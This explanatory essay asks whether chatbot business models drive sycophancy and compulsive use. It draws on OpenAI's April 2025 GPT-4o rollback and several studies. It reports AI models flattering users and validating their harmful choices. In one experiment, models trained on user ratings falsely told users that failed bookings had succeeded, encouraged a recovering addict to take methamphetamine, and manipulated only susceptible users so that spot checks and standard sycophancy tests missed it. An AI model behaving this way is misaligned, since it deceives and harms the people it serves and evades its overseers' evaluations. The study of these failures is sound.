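Developers usually combine several signals into one score, so the weight on each signal matters as much as what it measures. Suppose a best man asks whether his speech is ready. A candid answer would recommend cutting it by half and dropping the story about the groom's former girlfriend, while a flattering one would call the speech wonderful and correct two commas.

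Suppose a quality signal gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70, because the commas did need correcting. Users approve of the candid answer 60% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

| Hypothetical weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
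| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid |
| 15% | 0.77 | 0.73 | Candid |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 | Flattering |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on approval passes 25%. Two teams might each propose a new signal that partly reflects what users like and adds 15 percentage points to that weight. Either team can test its change alone and find that the candid answer still wins. When the company combines the changes, the flattering answer wins, although quality still makes up 70% of the score and neither team set out to reward flattery.

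### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By its own account, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier chats) and more recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

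Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before release, the new version of GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and A/B tests suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it.

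OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers despite a few experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

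The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that an OpenAI model designer said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts from before and after Sunday's fix. The earlier one instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and, if it seemed natural, to keep the conversation going, while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI's explanations focus on training, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the prompt.

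Those explanations also changed within a few days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 is more tentative, offering an "early assessment" that several changes "may have played a part". It is also more specific, which makes it more believable. But OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the results of retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders have to take its diagnosis largely on trust.

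### What the A/B tests measured

OpenAI wrote that users "liked" the new version, which is ambiguous. A New York Times investigation that November, republished by The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reported that people who tried the version were also more likely to come back each day. If so, the company released the model despite its own staff's doubts, partly because it increased retention.

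The Times also reported a clearer warning than OpenAI did. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes the newspaper's report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model. The Times described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going" and too quick to validate users, and reported that OpenAI overruled the team after the A/B tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the company overruled a specific objection to get more return visits, rather than misjudging a vague unease, its decision would be close to what the third step of the incentive argument predicts.

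OpenAI's leaders had some warning before the tests. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

The company remained interested in return visits after the episode. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition from rivals, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He wrote that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder connects this pressure to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which only rapid revenue growth could justify.

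Increasing daily users by five percent was a demanding goal for a product that already had hundreds of millions of them, but there was more than one way to pursue it. Faster answers would help, and a friendlier tone might too.

### Ten months before the ads

ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025 and wouldn't for about another ten months, so no advertiser was paying for the extra visits that the flattering version produced. This rules out the simplest advertising explanation, that the chatbot got worse after the company started selling ads.

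This doesn't rule out the way free products are funded as an influence. Return visits could still bring OpenAI new subscribers and please its investors. A company can also build an audience first and sell ads to it later, as many websites have done, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose the April version for that reason.

The quick withdrawal is evidence against the most cynical interpretation. Four days after OpenAI started releasing a version that had done well in its tests, it removed that version. Public ridicule gave it a good reason to hurry, since screenshots of absurd praise were bad advertising for a product that people use for serious work. The fifth step of the argument has to allow for this kind of restraint, which worked here because the flattery was so obvious. A version that was only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same tests and stayed.

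The arrival of ads did not bring the old behaviour back either. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, four days after it began showing ads. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, and that many of them protested because they found its replacement cold. The timing suggests that OpenAI was not putting the retention of its most attached users above everything else, although losing such a small group would also have cost it little revenue.

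### Training for engagement or approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to separate out the effect of the ratings. Researchers have isolated that kind of pressure in experiments, starting with one on real users.

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues described how the company trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept the conversation going. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

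Chai has given the clearest public demonstration that a company can turn an engagement metric into a chatbot's behaviour. It made conversations considerably longer without retraining the underlying model, GPT-J, but didn't measure whether users were better off. GPT-J was weak even by the standards of 2023, so the scoring may have worked largely by removing dull or incoherent replies, which would have been good for everyone. With a fluent model, the same method has fewer bad replies to remove, so any further gain in conversation length has to come from other changes to the replies.

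*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, looked for the harm that Chai's experiment couldn't detect. The researchers trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by another language model, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. In the booking task, models learned to tell users that failed reservations had gone through, because users gave good ratings to good news. In one simulated conversation, a trained model encouraged a man recovering from addiction to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through his working week.

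In a further test, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest. This would barely change an average over all users. If a model treats 98 people in 100 well and tells the other two what they want to hear, its ratings go up, and a spot check of 20 conversations has about a two in three chance of missing both. Standard sycophancy tests also did a poor job of detecting the change, much as OpenAI's automated tests did a few months later.

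But the researchers designed the susceptible simulated users to reward manipulation with high ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training does when users give such ratings, but not how often real people give them. These models were also trained mainly on user ratings, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out harmful answers. This helped in some settings, but in others the models became more subtly manipulative.

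El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on what the audiences preferred. The audiences were language models playing people with different backgrounds.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
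| Winning votes | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These headline figures from the paper are relative increases, so the last one means that disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it. The models behaved this way even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

The result is relevant to whether competition protects users, because competition was the source of the pressure in this experiment. Each model did better by pleasing the audience more than its rivals did, and the audience could not check what it read. These conditions fit a sales pitch better than long-term use of a chatbot, where the user eventually finds out, for example, whether a promised reservation exists. But they fit conversations about a user's own talents or grievances fairly well, since nothing may ever prove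 the chatbot wrong.

These experiments show that training for approval or engagement can produce manipulation and deception. None of them varied how a company makes money, and a developer with any business model could make the mistake of training a model this way.

### Which links are on record

The path from money to behaviour is better documented in the middle than at either end.

| Link | Best evidence | Standing |
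| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goal → product metric | OpenAI's October 2025 goal of 5% more daily users | Reported by employees |
| Product metric → choice of version | The decision to release the April 2025 update | Admitted for users' approval, reported for return visits |
| User ratings → reward signal | OpenAI's description of the same update | Admitted |
| Reward signal → flattery | OpenAI's diagnosis, and experiments on other models | Likely, but OpenAI has published no clean test |
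| Source of revenue → any of these | The timing of goals and changes | Inferred |

Only Chai has published every technical step from the metric to the longer conversations. For OpenAI, the evidence for the last row is weak. No public document shows that anyone there chose a reward signal because of how ChatGPT earns money. The October announcement mentioned competition, but a company with only paying subscribers could have written the same thing.

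OpenAI could settle the fourth row fairly easily by retraining the April update without the ratings and comparing the two models. Settling the last row would require internal records from before and after a change in what the company was trying to maximize, and such a change has just taken place.

### Revenue as the "north star"

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report of the memo. Brockman said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before taking it on, instead of pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also said most projects should have a time horizon of about six months rather than two years.

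OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its revenue has stalled. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target.

Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the revenue a company expects in future, as Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, explains. It isn't a standard accounting measure, and OpenAI hasn't published a formula, but the usual calculation is

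present value = revenue this year + (revenue next year) / (1 + *r*) + (revenue in two years) / (1 + *r*)² + …

where *r* is the discount rate, or how much less a dollar is worth for each year the company has to wait for it.

The memo could weaken the pressure for engagement. Unlike a goal of more weekly users, a revenue goal doesn't reward a team for attracting free users who cost more to serve than they bring in. Brockman also wrote that using computing power more efficiently would free it for "revenue-generating purposes", which makes a 60-message chat with a free user look even less attractive. At their latest rate, ads bring in only about 6% of the company's revenue. The quickest way to raise the total is probably to sell more to businesses, which pay for correct work. If OpenAI uses the same underlying models for businesses and consumers, ordinary users could get a less flattering chatbot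 as a side effect.

The memo could also make things worse for those users. A team under pressure to show revenue has reason to add more ads, make conversations more commercial or tighten the free plan's limits. It also still gains from subscribers who feel attached to the chatbot. A metric that required "a second step" at least tied a pleasing answer less directly to the money it might earn.

A company's decisions about ads depend heavily on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a more intrusive kind of ad would bring in $10 million at once but annoy enough people to cost $2 million a year in lost subscriptions from then on. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost subscriptions have a present value of $20 million, and the company should drop the idea. At 25%, they are worth only $8 million, and the ad looks profitable. A team that counted only the first six months would weigh a loss of about $1 million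 against the $10 million gain.

Time-discounted revenue, if calculated properly, gives a company a much more direct reason to protect users' trust than the number of weekly users does. But the company has to estimate the future loss from damaging that trust, while the gain is much easier to measure. The six-month rule concerns how long projects should take, not how far ahead to count revenue, though a team that plans in half-years may well come to judge its results over the same period.

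*When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that OpenAI still plans to increase its number of weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. It also reports that Brockman said the free and cheap plans are staying, but warned that the company would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay" before bringing a new capability to everyone. The first effect on free users may be a longer wait for the better model, rather than flattery or pressure to keep chatting.

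## Sycophancy and whether funding explains it

Because a chatbot may agree with someone who is right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a chatbot endorses a claim, a preference or someone's opinion of themselves when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Researchers can't measure sycophancy just by counting how often a chatbot agrees, because they also have to know when it should have disagreed.

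### Kindness and flattery

Courtesy and empathy don't require a chatbot to endorse anything. It can acknowledge that someone is upset without taking their side, or correct a mistake without making them feel stupid.

| The user's message | A kind answer | A sycophantic answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia | Corrects this to Canberra and adds that many people make the same mistake | Agrees |
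| Plans a coffee kiosk with rent of $6,000 a month, selling 60 cups a day at a profit of $2 each before rent | Likes the location but points out that the kiosk would lose about $2,400 a month | Calls the plan brilliant and suggests names |
| Missed a partner's birthday dinner to finish some work, and thinks the partner is overreacting | Sympathizes about the workload and asks how the evening looked to the partner | Praises the user's work ethic and blames the partner |

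Anyone can look up the capital and check most of the argument about the kiosk with arithmetic. The quarrel is harder to judge because the chatbot has heard only one side. But a researcher can test for flattery without knowing who is to blame, by describing the same quarrel from the partner's point of view and seeing whether the chatbot then backs the partner. If it tells each of them that the other is to blame, it is flattering at least one of them.

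In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used a version of this test with 1,000 disputes. They also measured milder behaviour, such as softening criticism, which can be ordinary politeness. The results depend heavily on what researchers count as sycophancy. Klem and Peters point out that two established tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

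*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement. This distinction is useful because an excited tone is only annoying if the chatbot still mentions a problem such as a $2,400 loss.

### Advice about other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines social sycophancy, its term for a model affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who confesses to behaving badly that they did nothing wrong, which may be what they hoped to hear. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

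An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the tests in more detail. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

This result probably overstates the problem. An impartial model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would also look sycophantic, because on these posts it could disagree only in the author's favor. Testing both sides of a dispute avoids much of this difficulty.

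Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone. The models endorsed the behaviour in 47% of the answers that either approved or disapproved of it. The median model took a clear position on only 1,432 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the behaviour in roughly 10% of the full set.

The researchers then ran experiments to test whether flattering advice affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute in which most people thought the narrator was wrong. Each participant saw either an AI answer that supported the narrator or one that agreed with the majority, and then answered as if they were the narrator. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version.

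| Effect of the sycophantic version, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in having been right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

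The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Someone who spends eight rounds discussing their own feelings may not think much about why the other person was angry.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but it left them less willing to apologize. A company that relied on those ratings would still choose the sycophantic version.

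The experiments measured what people intended to do but not whether anyone later apologized. They also compared two chatbots without a group that used neither, so some of the gap could come from the non-sycophantic version making people more willing to apologize than they would have been on their own.

### When slanted advice still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, investing and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without AI, some after talking to a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more sycophantic version.

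The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the view the person already leaned toward. The researchers expected that if people took this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions would end up further apart. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% predicted this outcome.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups' decisions by about a fifth. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations were supporting, left the gap about where it was without AI, so the extra sycophancy removed the benefit of the advice but didn't make people's decisions more extreme.

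Slanted advice can help because it still contains information. The 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations that opposed the person's initial leaning may include something the person hadn't thought of. People may also learn to discount flattery, as employers learn to discount the praise in reference letters. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less.

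These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. In a decision about investing, the chatbot has the rules and can supply facts that the user lacks. In a quarrel, nearly all its information comes from the user, who may have left out their own bad behavior. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks did involve fairness or generosity, and the chatbot didn't push people apart in those either. But no participant had to justify their past behavior to someone in their daily life.

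Sycophancy is most dangerous when the user wants approval and the chatbot has no independent information. For example, a flattering chatbot may give decent tax advice but poor marriage advice, where its only information is the user's account.

### How often people ask for such advice

Anthropic studied a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Around 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness and 12% concerned relationships.

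According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures imply that about one conversation in 185 contained sycophantic personal advice. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the high rates in two categories reflect poorly on the company.

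A rate that low still affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests to ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*), though that category is much broader than personal decisions. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on conversations shared by American ChatGPT users, found that one in ten conversations was mainly about health, where false reassurance about a symptom such as chest pain could do more harm than undeserved praise for a poem.

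### Does revenue from use explain it?

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that companies make chatbots sycophantic mainly to earn more from each user. If they did, models that bring in no money from use should be less sycophantic. But Cheng and colleagues found widespread sycophancy in models that anyone can download and run, including some from Meta and Mistral. Developers earn nothing when someone runs such a model at home. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 further models from 17 companies and found that every one gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

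Developers of free models might copy the methods or data of companies that profit from engagement. The fact that both groups' models tend to be sycophantic therefore shows only that sycophancy can arise without a payment for each use.

Klem and Peters come closest to comparing products by how they are funded. They sent the same prompts to four companies' models through both the consumer chatbot and the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software use the model directly and usually charges by the amount of text. The table gives the share of sycophantic results, with all their measures combined.

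| Model | API | Consumer chatbot | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% | +18.0 |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% | +18.4 |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% | −7.8 |

Three of the four models were less sycophantic through the API than in the consumer chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if charging by the message caused sycophancy. Advertising doesn't explain the gap either, because it was as large for Claude, which has no ads, as for ChatGPT. DeepSeek was the exception, mostly because of the test that used both sides of a dispute. Its model cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through the API, compared with 43.0% in the consumer chatbot.

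The comparison can't isolate the effect of funding, because consumer chatbots also have their own system prompts, safety features and other settings. A company may tell its consumer chatbot to be warm because people like warmth, whether or not they pay. Klem and Peters cite an earlier comparison of longer conversations in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Whether the chatbot or the API is more sycophantic evidently depends on the model and the kind of flattery.

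### What raters and users prefer

Another explanation is that people like agreement and developers train models on what people like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with three public datasets in which people chose between answers. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The last column covers only cases where the user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship.

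| Dataset | Who chose | All claims, percentage points | Invalid moral or personal claims, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is where Cheng and colleagues found harm. The Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So "human feedback" is too broad an explanation for sycophancy, and a developer can change what a model learns by changing who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

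Even a weak preference can matter if training magnifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge that favored values such as supportiveness and empathy, then compared it with versions trained to favor the opposite values. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to about 3 points after 1,000. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but under the judge's written instructions for supportiveness, answers that validated the user's views scored higher. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

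Personalization had a larger effect. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to the information about the user. The profiles described invented people, and the memories real chatbots store may be less complete.

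Bhattacharjee and most of the other researchers work at Meta, which has an interest in showing that ordinary user ratings are mostly harmless. But Meta also personalizes its products heavily, so the finding about profiles is awkward for the company and therefore more believable.

Preferences explain how a model becomes sycophantic, and funding may help explain why a company doesn't correct it. A company that needs people to return has a reason to value their immediate approval, and one that sells personalized ads has a reason to remember more about them.

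Companies can reduce sycophancy when they try. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, after the company added training data on that kind of conversation. The improvement also extended to other topics.

### Agreement as a way to avoid being checked

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which sycophancy benefits the company even though nobody rewards agreement. The company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. The user doesn't know how reliable it is on the topic she is asking about, so she judges it partly by its answers.

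Suppose a user thinks her used car is worth $10,000, and the chatbot finds a few listings that suggest $14,000. Because the evidence is thin, its best estimate is between the two, say $12,000. A chatbot with excellent evidence for $14,000 would go much further from her guess, perhaps to $13,600. An answer far from her guess is therefore a sign of good evidence, so a weaker chatbot can appear better informed by exaggerating and saying $13,000. Such exaggeration is the opposite of sycophancy, which in the model means giving an answer closer to the user's guess than the chatbot's own best estimate.

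If the user checks every answer equally often, the weaker chatbot still gains by exaggerating, though less. But people usually check surprising answers more often. The user accepts an estimate of $10,500 because it sounds about right, but goes to a dealer for a second opinion if the chatbot says $13,600. Checks hurt the weaker chatbot because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so if surprising answers attract enough extra checks, it does better to say $11,000 and avoid a check.

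The company chooses a general way of answering in advance, so it doesn't have to plan sycophancy for each question. The approach that best protects the chatbot's reputation is sycophantic for at least some answers.

Cheng and Reshidi's theory has the advantage of predicting differences between topics. In their theory, sycophancy disappears when the chatbot is nearly as reliable as advertised, because there is little unreliability to hide. They cite research in which models adopted a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits the theory, although a simpler explanation is that the models were better at the mathematics.

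The theory explains flattery less well, because a chatbot doesn't need to call a question brilliant to avoid a fact check. It also fits poorly with the high rates of sycophancy Anthropic reported for spirituality and relationships. There is often nothing to check in those conversations, and in the model a chatbot should be bold when nobody can check its answers. The theory is about estimates of things that have a true value, such as the price of a car, so it may not apply to a quarrel.

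Money still plays a part in this theory, because the company protects its chatbot's reputation to keep users from leaving once they decide the chatbot is less reliable than advertised. Losing users would matter as much to a company funded by subscriptions as to one funded by ads. An experiment could test the theory by training one model with users who check answers at random and another with users who check only surprising ones. If the second model didn't become more sycophantic than the first, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

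### A comparison that would isolate funding

The most direct test would compare two plans that use the same model but earn money differently. ChatGPT's Go plan carries ads and its Plus plan doesn't. A researcher could send both the same 1,000 disputes, told from each side, with memory turned off. Klem and Peters have released the software they used to prompt consumer chatbots automatically, so this would not be hard.

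Another test would be to compare one product before and after it introduced ads, using countries where it had no ads as a control. Kaiser and Schulze did this for shop visits from ChatGPT.

No published study appears to have made either comparison. If answers were more sycophantic on the plan with ads, that would be good evidence that funding matters, provided the two plans had otherwise similar settings. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because if OpenAI trains one model for everyone, the need to keep users could make that model more flattering on the plans without ads too.

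Finding that kind of influence would require the company's internal records. If those records showed that the company had repeatedly rejected less sycophantic versions of a model because fewer people came back, funding would be a much better explanation for sycophancy than it is now.

### Does flattery drive users away?

A company that depends on returning users might have good reason to avoid flattery, because people get tired of it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating or said they had lost trust in the chatbot because of it. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others gave Claude or Gemini the same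 prompt they had given ChatGPT and got criticism that ChatGPT had left out.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. Models have not become more sycophantic since 2024 on the researchers' main measure, though they might have if companies were competing to flatter users.

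But people can object only to flattery they notice. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise of their startup idea has no reason to complain. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using words related to sycophancy, so they were bound to find people who had noticed it. They also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were lonely or dealing with trauma, and some described the chatbot's support as valuable.

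The two sets of experiments are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike too much. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that wasn't. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred a sycophantic chatbot to an even more sycophantic one. They suggest that companies may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

If so, a business that followed its users' preferences would end up with a chatbot pleasantly biased in their favor. Neither group of researchers followed people for months, so users might still come to value a franker chatbot after flattering advice had gone wrong a few times. But they would first have to connect the failed kiosk or the lost friendship with the advice, which could be hard because the chatbot had told them they were right.

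## Compulsive use of chatbots

People who use a chatbot compulsively would, on reflection, rather stop, whereas people misled by flattery may never notice. Time spent is a poor measure of compulsive use. A translator who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and is glad to do so is a heavy user. Someone with diabetes who plans every dinner with a chatbot and struggles without it is reliant on it, which may be no more worrying than relying on glasses. Someone who means to say good night at eleven but is still chatting at one, and has broken that resolution twice this week, is using the chatbot compulsively, even though the translator spends three times as long.

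The three can overlap, and a person's stated regret isn't enough to tell which one it is. People may say they should use their phones less because it sounds respectable. What they choose before they are tempted is better evidence.

### Two kinds of long session

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, also explains why a company can't identify compulsive use from session length. A session may be long because the reflective self stays interested, or because the content has high "moreishness", the researchers' term for the probability *p* that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next item.

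Let *q* be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. Let *v* be the average value of an item the reflective self wants, on a scale where the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1. Then, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The moreishness term lengthens the session and lowers its value by the same amount. In the hypothetical example below, *v* is 3.

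| Version of the product | Items wanted | Unwanted extra items | Session length | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (*p* = 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| More interesting (*p* = 0.5) | 7 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

An A/B test of either new version against the original would show sessions growing from five items to eight, even though one change nearly doubles the value of a visit and the other nearly halves it. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen until they reach 12 items, when a visit is worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes the user stop visiting, so session length drops to zero after rising steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some very active users suddenly delete their accounts.

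The model describes a feed, where the next item appears automatically. With a chatbot, the user has to think of the next question, which gives them a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Chatbots should therefore be easier to stop using than video feeds, unless the chatbot suggests the next question and the user only has to type "yes".

### Measuring self-control

Economists have measured the gap between what people do on social media and what they would choose for themselves. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment in which 1,933 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

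The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members were still using the apps 12 minutes less a day than the control group. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less for a time made it easier to keep using them less.

Habits can be good, so the researchers also tested self-control. They let another randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

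Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model, and participants chose to cut their use by about half as much. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

By one estimate, this overuse costs American users a total of about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can therefore use a product more than they want to and still be better off having it.

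Allcott and colleagues also suggest a way to tell addictive features from engaging ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would keep an engaging feature and remove an addictive one. A chatbot company could easily apply this test by asking new users whether they want suggested follow-up questions and respecting their answers.

For most people, general chatbots offer much less opportunity for overuse than social media does. According to OpenAI figures reported in MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Compulsive use is probably a problem for a minority, so it would barely show in an average across all users.

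### The teasers of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised better conversational flow and fewer "unnecessary dead ends". By March 7, Reddit users were comparing examples of ChatGPT's new habit of answering a question and then hinting at something it had left out. After advising one user on a wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s hairstyle, it mentioned "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut. It offered to tell another user a "life changing hack" that took three minutes.

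Offering more help is often useful. If a chatbot says it can also explain the risks of an operation, the user knows what is on offer and can decline. The wolf-cut teaser leaves out what the user needs to know to decide whether to ask. If the mistake really could ruin the haircut, the chatbot should have described it in the answer. Worse still, according to MediaCat UK, some users complained that the promised information never came or didn't exist.

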